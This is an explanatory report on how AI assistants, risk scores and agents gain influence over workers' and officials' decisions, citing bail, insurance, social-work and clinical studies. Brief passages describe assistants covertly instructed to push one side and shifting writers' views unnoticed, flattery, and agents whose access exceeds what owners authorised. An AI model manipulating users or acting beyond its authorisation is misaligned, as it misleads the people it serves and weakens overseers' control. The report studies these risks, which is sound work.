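# How AI assistants acquire influence over staff and users in organisations and public services

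## What does it mean for an AI assistant to have influence at work?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft and summarise documents, or recommend what to do with a case. Employees use them, and so do members of the public who deal with a company or government office. The assistants work alongside older software that scores people for risk or applies written rules to their claims. A person often still signs the decision, but what the software showed them may have changed it. Economists, sociologists and psychologists have studied how this happens, and they do not always use the same terms.

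Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found that 35% of UK businesses with ten or more staff used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. Some 18% used large language models, the software behind chat assistants, and only one adopter in ten described its use as extensive. Employees seem to be ahead of employers, with 55% reporting that they used AI for work or education. That figure is not directly comparable because it includes study, but the ONS suggests that some staff may be picking up the tools on their own, which means an assistant can shape work in an organisation that never decided to adopt one.

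### Influence, trust, reliance, authority and legitimacy

*Influence* is the difference that a system's output makes to what a person decides, believes or does. Agreement alone does not prove influence, because the person might have done the same without the output. If an assistant recommends an employee for a job and the manager would have picked that employee anyway, the assistant has had no influence.

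This report takes its definitions of four terms related to influence from *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), a review of research on how people and machines affect one another. *Trust* is a person's expectation that a system is competent and reliable. *Reliance* is using its output in a decision, with or without trust. *Authority* is the decision rights and expectations of compliance that an organisation attaches to that output. *Legitimacy* is people's belief that this arrangement is appropriate.

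In everyday talk these run together, but each can exist without the others:

- Trust without reliance: a caseworker (a frontline official who handles individual claims) thinks highly of a drafting tool and still writes the letter to a bereaved family herself.
- Authority without trust: warehouse staff think the scheduling software is poor, and follow it because the procedure leaves them no alternative.
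- Influence without authority: an employee asks a chatbot on his own phone how to answer a complaint and changes his reply, though his employer has given the chatbot no standing at all.
- Reliance without influence: a manager checks her choice against the system's, finds that they match, and goes ahead as planned.
- Trust without legitimacy: staff believe that the system's advice is good and deny that it has any business settling what they do.

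Some survey evidence suggests that people can welcome an AI system without granting it the right to decide. *UK employees want AI at work, but insist humans remain accountable* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 UK employees by ICS.AI, a company that sells AI systems to public bodies. About 62% were excited about AI at work, but 7% were comfortable with fully autonomous AI decisions. A vendor's press release is weak evidence for the exact numbers, though a gap that wide is hard to explain by question wording alone.

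A survey of trust therefore cannot replace a measure of influence. Yasseri and colleagues want researchers to connect the trust people report with whether they accept, check or reject AI outputs.

### The same recommendation as a suggestion and as a default

The chapter by Yasseri and colleagues gives the example of an AI system that recommends how to allocate work among staff. Under one arrangement, staff can question the recommendation and a human manager decides whether to adopt it. Under another, the same recommendation becomes the assignment, and any employee who wants to depart from it must justify doing so. The software is identical in both, but it has more influence in the second because the organisation has changed the rules about compliance and objection.

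If the assistant's recommendation is only a suggestion, a busy manager who never opens the list will allocate the work as she always has. If it is a *default*, meaning the outcome that takes effect unless someone acts to change it, the work is allocated as the assistant recommended even if she never looks. Disagreeing also takes more effort, and that effort now falls to the employee. The manager could ignore a suggestion without explaining why, but an employee who rejects an assignment has to find time to write an explanation and go on record as departing from procedure.

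Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations, and in 60 cases the manager would have chosen the same person anyway. The software could change the outcome in the other 40. If the recommendations are presented as suggestions, perhaps she adopts 10 of those 40 because she thinks they are good ideas. If they are defaults, perhaps someone objects strongly enough to write a justification in 10 of the 40 cases, and the other 30 stand. The system's influence has tripled, from 10 decisions to 30, with no improvement in its advice. An auditor who measured influence only by how often the final allocation matched the recommendation would see a rise from 70% to 90%, and would badly overstate the influence in both arrangements.

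Yasseri and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and do not base it on an experiment. It shows that influence can grow while the technology stays the same. How much influence grows in a real office depends on how often staff disagree with the system and what they lose by objecting.

### Who may decide, and whose judgement settles the matter

Economists had terms for part of this long before chat assistants existed. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it in practice. Top executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose.

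Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose among projects, and neither knows at the outset what each project would yield. The superior investigates and learns the payoffs with probability *E*; the subordinate learns them with probability *e*. A superior who knows the payoffs picks her own favourite and has no need of advice. If she does not know them, she does better to accept an informed subordinate's proposal than to guess, because a bad guess could do real damage and because the two parties' interests overlap to some degree. Aghion and Tirole write the overlap as *α*, the fraction of her best possible profit *B* that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Leaving aside what it costs her to investigate, her expected profit is

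*E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B*

The subordinate's judgement decides a case when he knows the payoffs and his superior does not. This happens with probability *(1 − E)·e*, where *E* is the probability that she knows them and *e* the probability that he does. If she looks properly into one case in five and he has mastered nine in ten, her judgement decides 20% of the cases and his decides 72%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. She keeps the right to overrule him in every case. Overload and urgency reduce her influence further because they leave her less time for each proposal, which lowers *E*.

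Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies this to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) reaches a similar view about research teams, and adds that approval is meaningful only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and refuse. Without those powers, approval risks becoming a formality, especially under automation bias, the habit of following an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. In the ICS.AI survey, the largest group of employees, 46%, expected a human to sign off AI recommendations, but a signature secures only formal authority and does little for *E*.

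*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) cautions that theories about human subordinates largely predate modern AI and do not consider a decision-maker that is itself an AI model. In Aghion and Tirole's account, the subordinate has a career to think of and puts more effort into finding things out when he expects to get his way. Neither is true of a chat assistant. Aghion and Tirole also assume that a subordinate who knows nothing will say so, because backing a bad project would hurt him too. An assistant bears no such loss and can produce a fluent recommendation on thin evidence, which leaves the superior unable to tell the 72% of cases from the 8%. Their point about information still seems to apply, because someone who has the right to decide but no time to investigate will tend to accept what the assistant provides.

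### The place in the workflow and the system's dispositions

An assistant's influence may come from its *place in the workflow*: when its output arrives, who sees it, what happens if nobody acts, and how hard it is to depart from it. In the work-allocation example, the last two changed while the software stayed the same. Influence may also come from the system's *dispositions*, its stable tendencies in behaviour, such as hedging, agreeing with the user, persuading, or pursuing a goal.

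"Disposition" here means only a pattern in an assistant's outputs. An assistant that sides with its users in nine conversations out of ten has an agreeable disposition, whether or not anything inside it resembles a wish to please. Yasseri and colleagues also distinguish the observable behaviour of machines from the intention or understanding that people attribute to them.

Park's experiments show how to measure a disposition on those terms. Park gave 20 business decisions, each with two options, to four language models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Meta's Llama before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as safety and honesty. Repeated runs with neutral wording gave a baseline, the share of runs in which the model favoured its usual option. Park then reworded the scenarios to add pressure, such as a crisis, and checked whether the majority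 recommendation flipped. Llama was substantially less able to shift its recommendation after alignment training than before, and GPT and Claude were at least comparably rigid.

Park also calculates the minimum change in a model's behaviour needed to flip its recommendation, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. From a baseline of 90% the distance is about 0.51 units and from 99% it is about 1.61, so a tendency that looks only slightly firmer can be three times as hard to reverse. An organisation's prompts and workflow rules can move a model only within the range its vendor's training allows, so an employer has almost complete control over the assistant's role in the work but only partial control over its dispositions. These experiments record what the models recommended, but not whether the recommendations affected managers'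 decisions, and even a model with firm tendencies has no influence if nobody reads its output.

To separate the two sources of influence, a study has to hold one constant and vary the other. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that did this. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Some played against a human and some against a bot, and the researchers told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was, so that the label varied separately from the behaviour. The bots were better than humans at getting participants to cooperate, but telling participants that they were playing a bot removed the advantage.

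Workplace research seldom compares different ways of allocating decisions while keeping the AI tool the same. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) describes two manufacturers with the same AI tools. At one, supervisors receive the recommendations and workers receive instructions. At the other, which does better, operators may act on a recommendation or override it. This comparison is a vignette, and the studies cited for it do not quite test it. One found that an assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, but this shows a difference between workers, not between ways of allocating decisions. Of the 120 papers in Espinal Maya's systematic review, 14 dealt directly with who has the authority to decide.

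### Scores, rules, assistants and agents

These studies cover several kinds of software. A *risk score* is a number or category that predicts an outcome for a case, such as the chance that a claim is fraudulent. It does not converse or pursue goals. *Rule-based automation* applies conditions that someone set in advance, for example stopping a payment when recorded income passes a limit. A *chat assistant* uses a language model to answer questions, draft text or summarise in conversation. An *agent* can also act, for example by issuing a refund or changing a record itself.

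The step from assistant to agent is larger than it may look. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper mostly about far graver dangers, points out that permission to act removes a chance to review actions beforehand, and can change how fast consequences arrive and whether anyone can reverse them. It also notes that a system's technical access may exceed what its owner has authorised.

Large companies are taking that step fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), based on McKinsey's annual survey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Most agents probably do modest work. *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (EY, 2026), based on a survey of 1,754 senior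 leaders, found that 83% of organisations used agents for lower-risk internal tasks such as searching and summarising documents, but 41% let them make or approve material business decisions. Both surveys rely on what managers told a consultancy.

Much of the field evidence on influence concerns risk scores and rule-based automation. The findings most likely to apply to assistants and agents as well are those about defaults, deadlines and the duty to justify a refusal. These affect an employee's time and accountability, and there is no obvious reason why they would stop doing so when a language model replaces a risk score, though this is an inference that still needs to be tested.

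Findings from studies of scores about how people respond to the output itself apply less well to AI assistants. Park notes that a prediction is an input to a decision, whereas a language model proposes an action and gives reasons for it. A caseworker who sees a risk score of 7 out of 10 must still work out what to do about it, but a drafted refusal letter gives her the decision, the grounds and the wording. An assistant can also flatter her or argue back, which studies of scores could not have captured. Not every difference increases the assistant's influence, since she can ask it to make the opposite case, which she cannot do with a score.

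The older evidence applies even less to agents. Studies of scores often count how many recommendations officials override before a decision takes effect. If an agent has already sent the payment or closed the case, the official has no recommendation to override and can correct the action only if they notice it and are able to undo it.

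## How does advice become something staff must justify refusing?

In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), the political scientist Herbert Simon wrote that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets someone else's decision guide his behaviour, "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision".

On this definition, a caseworker who refuses a claim because she finds the system's grounds for refusal convincing is acting on her own judgement, so she has not accepted its authority. She does accept it if she refuses the claim only because the system recommends that, or if she thinks the recommendation is wrong and complies anyway, although the file looks the same in all three cases.

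Simon took the idea of a *zone of acceptance* from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management. The zone is the range of instructions that a subordinate will follow without weighing them up. Simon had in mind subordinates who obey other people, but an organisation can widen the zone to include software's recommendations, without ordering staff to follow them, by making it harder or riskier to do anything else. Managers can require staff to give written reasons for departing from a recommendation, make the recommendation the default, measure staff on how closely they follow it, or let them take the blame when they depart from it and the case goes badly.

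### Who decides and who has to explain

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers about systems they used in their daily work. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five had jobs that software scheduled or steered, including two crew members at a multinational chain and a director of recruitment. The interviews took place at work, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system. For each system, Lee and colleagues asked who issued the decision that mattered and who had to justify it afterwards.

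They identify three roles. A system is an *assistant* if the worker makes the decision and answers for it, as the doctors did with software that flagged anomalies on scans. It is an *arbiter* if it produces the decision and the worker has to explain it to someone else. It is a *manager* if its output becomes the expected course of action and anyone who departs from it has to give reasons.

Recommendations from the same kind of decision-support software can be treated as advice in one workplace and as something close to an instruction in another. For the doctors, checking and overruling the software was part of good practice. The recruiter's colleagues expected him to start from the software's choice, and he said that choosing someone else "feels like the decision that needs defending". He could still do so if he was willing to explain his choice to the team.

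The bank employees had less discretion than that. Automated underwriting software approved or refused loans, and employees could not refuse its decisions but had to justify them to customers. One loan officer had two customers in very similar circumstances, one approved and one refused, and could only say sorry. Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or trouble with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had missed something important, but they had little means of recording an exception or changing the result. Lee and colleagues call this *accountability-authority asymmetry*, meaning that workers still answer for outcomes after the authority over those outcomes has shifted to a system.

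These expectations can also wear off. At the multinational chain, someone visited once a week to check that the crew were following the software's assignments. The crew complied for a while after being nagged, then went back to their own arrangements. A supply-chain analyst, however, complained that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

Sixteen interviews can show that these arrangements exist and what they are like for the people in them, but not how common they are. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that each role corresponds mainly to one line of work, so some of the apparent effect of an arbiter may come from working in a bank. They did not interview the people who chose the systems.

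### A model of what refusal costs

A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how these pressures combine. Suppose a worker will take blame *B* if a case goes wrong. Following the system's advice removes a share *s* of that blame, because she can point to the system. Departing from the advice takes effort *c*, such as the time to write a justification. It also adds a share *m* to her blame if the advice turns out to have been right, because she overruled it. Let *q* be her own estimate of the probability that the advice is wrong.

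If she follows the advice, her expected blame is *q(1 − s)B*. If she departs from it, she spends *c* whatever happens, and with probability *1 − q* she takes the larger blame *(1 + m)B*. To keep her own costs down, she should depart only if

*q(1 − s)B > c + (1 − q)(1 + m)B*

which is the same as

*q > (1 + m + c/B) / (2 + m − s)*

With *B* at 100 and everything else at zero, the threshold is 0.50, so she departs whenever she thinks the advice is more likely wrong than right. The other terms raise it:

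| What the organisation adds | How sure she must be that the advice is wrong |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| Effort of 5 to depart | 0.53 |
| 20% more blame for overruling good advice | 0.55 |
| Half the blame removed for following | 0.67 |
| All of these together | 0.74 |

A worker who is 65% sure that the advice is wrong will therefore follow it once all three are in place, even though she has not come to trust the system or changed her opinion of the case.

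With these numbers, protection from blame matters much more than paperwork. But paperwork matters more as the stakes fall, because the formula divides effort by *B*. If *B* is only 10, the same effort of 5 raises the threshold to 1, and she never departs from the advice, even when she is certain it is wrong. This happens whenever *s + c/B* is 1 or more. So a short form could end almost all disagreement about minor cases while making little difference to serious ones.

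The model does not account for the many workers who care about what happens to the client, or for people's tendency to defer to machines even when nobody would blame them either way. It also assumes that both kinds of mistake come to light, which is often untrue.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky's legislature attached a recommendation to a risk score that judges already had, which comes close to a real test of the recommendation's effect. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these decisions, made between March 2011 and June 2013.

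Throughout that period, court staff used the same checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. It gave up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 or more as high. A court officer described the case to a judge by phone within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival at the jail. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points, and the judge decided within a few minutes.

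In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words over the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. In the model's terms, *c* was close to zero. The law did not change how staff calculated the scores. If recommendations matter only for the information they contain, judges who already knew the risk level had no reason to decide differently.

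The legislature based its choice of cut-off more on policy than on prediction. About 90% of cases fell in the low or moderate groups, yet judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The legislature was worried about the growing number of people behind bars and covered every score below 14, though the same predictions could have supported the lower cut-off.

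Albright measured the effect in two ways. One compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, before and after the law (a differences-in-differences design). Among the cases that now carried a recommendation, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%. High-risk cases showed no similar rise.

The other was to look only at cases close to the cut-off, since a defendant who scored 13 is much like one who scored 14 (a differences-in-discontinuities design). After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. The recommendation cannot explain all of that gap, because defendants who scored 13 also had the milder label "moderate", and those who scored 14 were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when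 the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points, about 40% of the 16% base rate for defendants who scored 14.

Even this figure needed correcting, because the law both introduced the recommendations and required judges to consider risk levels they had previously been free to ignore. Some of the change might therefore have come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time.

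Albright estimated how much of the 6.2-point change came from the recommendation itself by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that boundary shifted decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges respond to a label equally strongly whenever they hear it, the ratio of these figures implies that they were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases before the law. New attention to the levels in the other 20% could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of 30–40%.

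The 50% figure covers all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, while the 30–40% covers only those near the cut-off, so the second is not a corrected version of the first. Albright also ran a simpler check on the least risky defendants, who had a misdemeanour charge and no risk points. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk, but release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. The study's main weakness is that its period before the law lasts less than three months, which makes the earlier estimates noisy.

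Albright attributes the result to liability. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can tell whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have behaved well. A recommendation to release gives the judge some protection because part of the blame may go to the legislature, Albright told McKay (2025, *Who decides?*). Anecdotes support this explanation. Judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for his removal after his office set low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

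The paper claims only that its results are consistent with this explanation. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect a law passed by the legislature, which would produce the same results. On either account, the judges were influenced by the recommendation's standing, since they already had nearly all the information in it.

### Why incarceration hardly fell

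Even after a 15-point increase from 31%, judges still required money or ordered detention in more than half of the cases where the law recommended otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who actually got out of jail rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years was lower than before the reform. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Some judges granted release without money bail to more than 70% of these defendants, while others almost never did.

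These findings are compatible with Albright's because the two studies count different things. Many defendants were already getting out by paying, so a judge who stops asking for money that a defendant would have paid changes the decision without changing the number of people in jail.

The effect on decisions also faded. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without bail rose by 13 points at first, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), which uses more than a million Kentucky cases, describes judges returning to their old habits. Albright's data end in mid-2013 and so miss much of this decline. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime had increased, so judges had some reason to resist the recommendation.

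In 2002 Virginia adopted a risk score that was meant to pick out the lowest-risk 25% of non-violent offenders, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. The share of eligible offenders whom judges diverted went from 34% to 33%. The strictest judges diverted around 20% of the low-risk offenders, and the most lenient almost 70%.

Stevenson and Doleac attribute much of this to how judges keep their jobs. Kentucky elects its trial judges, and people commonly believe that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who reoffends but may not notice when a judge locks up someone harmless. New Jersey introduced risk assessment as part of a wider bail reform, and its jail population fell sharply. The governor appoints judges there, and two governors in a row had championed reform.

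Kentucky judges who wanted to could use the recommendation to defend their decisions, and the rest could reject it with almost no effort by saying "flight risk" over the phone. The recruiter in Lee and colleagues' interviews had to persuade a roomful of colleagues, which is probably harder.

Judges can also cite a risk score to defend a decision they made for other reasons. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively to make punitive decisions look legitimate. Counting how often officials cite a system could therefore overstate its influence.

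### Judges before an election

If fear of blame matters, judges should follow a system more closely when a visible mistake would hurt them more. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this with judges who faced competitive partisan elections. The data covered 38,953 bail cases and 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in a fifth of the cases, and judges released about two-thirds of those defendants anyway.

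Just before the election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions went back to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have achieved little.

The model above cannot produce this result as it stands, because raising *B* makes both kinds of mistake more costly. An election mostly raises the cost of the mistake that voters can see. Suppose instead that jailing someone needlessly troubles only the judge's conscience, at a cost *D*, while a crime by someone she released against advice costs her *(1 + m)B*. She then releases a defendant against advice only if *qD > (1 − q)(1 + m)B*. With *D* and *B* both at 100 and *m* at 0.2, she must be 55% sure that the advice to detain is wrong. If an approaching election doubles *B*, she must be 71% sure. (These numbers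 are also invented.)

The study cannot show that the recommendation itself caused all of the change. Even without the algorithm, a nervous judge would hesitate to release the defendants it flagged as high risk.

Whether pressure to follow a system makes decisions worse depends on how good the human alternative is. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises another study by the same three economists, which found that only a small fraction of judges outperformed the algorithm. Most judges who overrule it may therefore be making worse decisions, but a rule that discourages all overruling will also stop the few judges who have good reason to do it.

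### Staff targets and the nH Predict dispute

Judges have unusual freedom to ignore advice, whereas most employees have a manager who reviews their work and can measure how far they stray from a system's output.

The best-known dispute about such a measure concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care in a nursing or rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. It came from naviHealth, which is owned by UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. UnitedHealth pays for this care under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans.

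In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT, a health news outlet, that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimates, and had then tightened the target to 1%. The same month, the families of two patients who had died sued in federal court in Minnesota. They alleged that the company had used the program in place of doctors' judgement and had disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the program's estimates. They also alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned. But according to the families, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, so the 90% figure cannot be used as an error rate for all denials.

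UnitedHealth replied that the lawsuit had no merit and that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. It described the program as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and said its coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The reply does not fully answer the allegation about targets, since an employee can make every decision herself and still have a manager who measures how far she departs from the estimate. A target also works differently from a duty to give reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that a case manager has 100 patients with an estimated stay of 20 days each, and that the target applies to her total. At 3% she has 60 extra days to allocate, and at 1% she has 20. At 1%, one patient who needs to stay twice as long as estimated would use up all 20, leaving none for anyone else, however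 good their reasons. If she only had to justify each extension, she could grant as many as she had good reasons for.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim allowed the families' claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. He dismissed their other claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. At that stage a court assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a claim, so he made no finding about how staff used nH Predict or whether the targets affected anyone's care. The case then moved to the exchange of evidence.

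## What does an assistant control when it summarises, drafts and sorts?

A Kentucky judge who rejected the recommendation to release a defendant had at least heard a description of the case and could weigh the recommendation against it. A caseworker who asks an assistant to summarise a 60-page file is in a weaker position, because most of what she knows about the case comes from the summary. Even if she has every right to decide as she likes and nobody is pressing her to agree, the assistant influences her if a different summary would have led her to a different decision.

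### Conclusions without the evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term *uncertainty absorption* for when someone draws inferences from a body of evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. For example, a social worker might visit a family, come away with mixed impressions, and write "home conditions adequate". Her manager then doesn't learn that her impressions were mixed. March and Simon pointed out that the recipient can hardly judge whether such an inference is right, and has to rely on confidence in whoever drew it.

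Large organisations depend on summaries, since a manager responsible for 200 cases cannot read 200 files. But a manager with doubts could always ring the social worker and ask what she saw. An assistant can also answer questions, but only from the file, and the manager won't think to ask unless she suspects that something is missing.

Suppose a tenant asks for priority rehousing. Her file holds ten relevant facts, and the assistant's summary has room for six. Two of the ten together decide the case: according to her doctor's letter, she cannot climb stairs, and according to the repair log, the lift in her building has been broken for months.

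If the assistant picked the six facts without regard to importance, there would be 210 possible selections. Of these, 70 would include both decisive facts, because there are 70 ways to fill the other four places from the remaining eight facts. The caseworker would therefore get both decisive facts in one case out of three. She would get only one in 112 of the 210 selections, and neither in 28.

Each of the 210 possible summaries contains six true and relevant facts, and nothing in the one she gets shows which selection it is. If the repair log is missing, she reads what looks like a complete account of a tenant who struggles with stairs and lives in a building with a lift. Links from each sentence to the original document would not help much, because she could use them to check only what the summary includes, and the fact she needs was left out.

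A good model does far better than chance. If it kept each decisive fact 95% of the time, independently of the other, both would survive in about 90% of cases. The caseworker still could not tell which summaries belonged to the other 10%. If she checked summaries against the full files, she would find a decisive fact missing from about one in ten, compared with two in three under random selection. Few people with a full caseload would keep checking at that rate. If someone then summarised the summary for a housing panel, with the same odds, both facts would reach the panel in about 81% of cases.

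Assuming that omissions are independent may overstate the model's reliability. A fact can be decisive because it is unusual, and a model that overlooks an unusual kind of fact in one file may overlook it in every similar file.

### AI notes in social work

Social workers in Britain increasingly use AI at an earlier stage, when they create the file. Transcription tools turn a recorded conversation into text. Some also produce summaries or recommendations, or fill in documents already formatted for a council's systems, according to *Transcribing trust* by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. CARE, a policy charity, reports in its briefing *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the institute found 85 local authorities were using such tools in social care.

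The institute published its report on them, *Scribe and Prejudice*, in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, the researchers interviewed 39 social workers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. They also spoke to senior staff who bought or evaluated the tools.

Almost all the social workers interviewed reported meaningful benefits from AI transcription tools, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports that they spent less time on administration, had a better work-life balance, and found it easier to build relationships with the people they were helping. Easier relationship-building also matters for accuracy, since a social worker who isn't taking notes can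 pay attention to the person in front of her.

The same study warned of a "great risk" that false information would enter care records. CARE mentions official records that contained mistaken warnings of suicidal ideation. A false warning like this could change how every later reader sees a parent or teenager.

Interviews cannot show how often this happens. They also do not compare AI notes with those written by staff, who are often tired, type up several visits from memory, and make mistakes too. Councils could have measured both, but their evaluations focused on efficiency and paid less attention to the effects on people receiving care. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch".

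The usual safeguard is that the social worker, who was in the room and so is well placed to check the note, does so and answers for it. But the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, a summary of the report, notes that social workers accept full responsibility for the tools while differing widely on how reliable the tools are and what human review involves. If she skims the note and misses an error, her manager, the next social worker and a court can't catch it by reading more carefully, because they weren't there and are relying on the note as evidence.

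Doctors who use similar software describe the same difficulty. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one clinical site, most doctors said they trusted the notes but checked them. Several found that checking took up some of the time they had saved. One could not check the notes from consultations in languages the doctor did not speak, and assumed the tool was accurate for them.

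People who are written about in AI-generated notes disagree about the use of these tools. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, surveyed 1,127 carers in England and sorted them into enthusiasts, cautious adopters, pragmatists and the resistant.

### Replies that doctors sent to patients

When an assistant writes the first draft, the person in charge becomes an editor. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors edit such drafts. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area and gave each of them 18 messages from fictitious patients. Each message came with an AI draft reply, which the physician could edit before "sending" it.

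Four of the drafts contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelt medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, and one corrected all four drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

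Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four physicians must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as proof of review would therefore overestimate how much checking went on. Ninety percent of the physicians trusted the drafts, and 75% thought they were safe to use.

Every physician in the study worked from AI drafts, so the study cannot show how many would have missed the same warning signs when writing from scratch. The physicians may also have been less careful because the simulation involved no real patients. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts made the physicians less vigilant. This is a form of automation bias, and it matches the example of the tenant's file, where a better summary gave the caseworker less reason to check.

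Doctors using these tools with real patients have been less satisfied with them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of those they used. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a larger study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply without one.

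A draft that a doctor throws away has little influence on the patient's care. But in the simulation, most drafts were fine, and the physicians let the bad ones through. If both findings hold, drafts will gain influence as they improve, and each remaining error will be more likely to reach a patient. The total number of errors reaching patients could still fall, because the drafts would contain fewer of them.

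### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

An assistant's draft can change what the person editing it believes, as well as what she sends. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused that they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

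People who wrote with a one-sided assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the assistant, so they were not simply letting it write for them. Haste explains some of the effect. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society), the assistant moved posts by 0.38 when people finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 when they took four to six minutes.

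In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. The shift in either direction was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. But few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did only 30% of those who disagreed.

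The experiment left two doubts. Jakesch and colleagues waited until people had written the post before asking about their earlier opinions. People who saw the suggestions also saw arguments that the unaided writers did not, and those arguments alone might have persuaded them.

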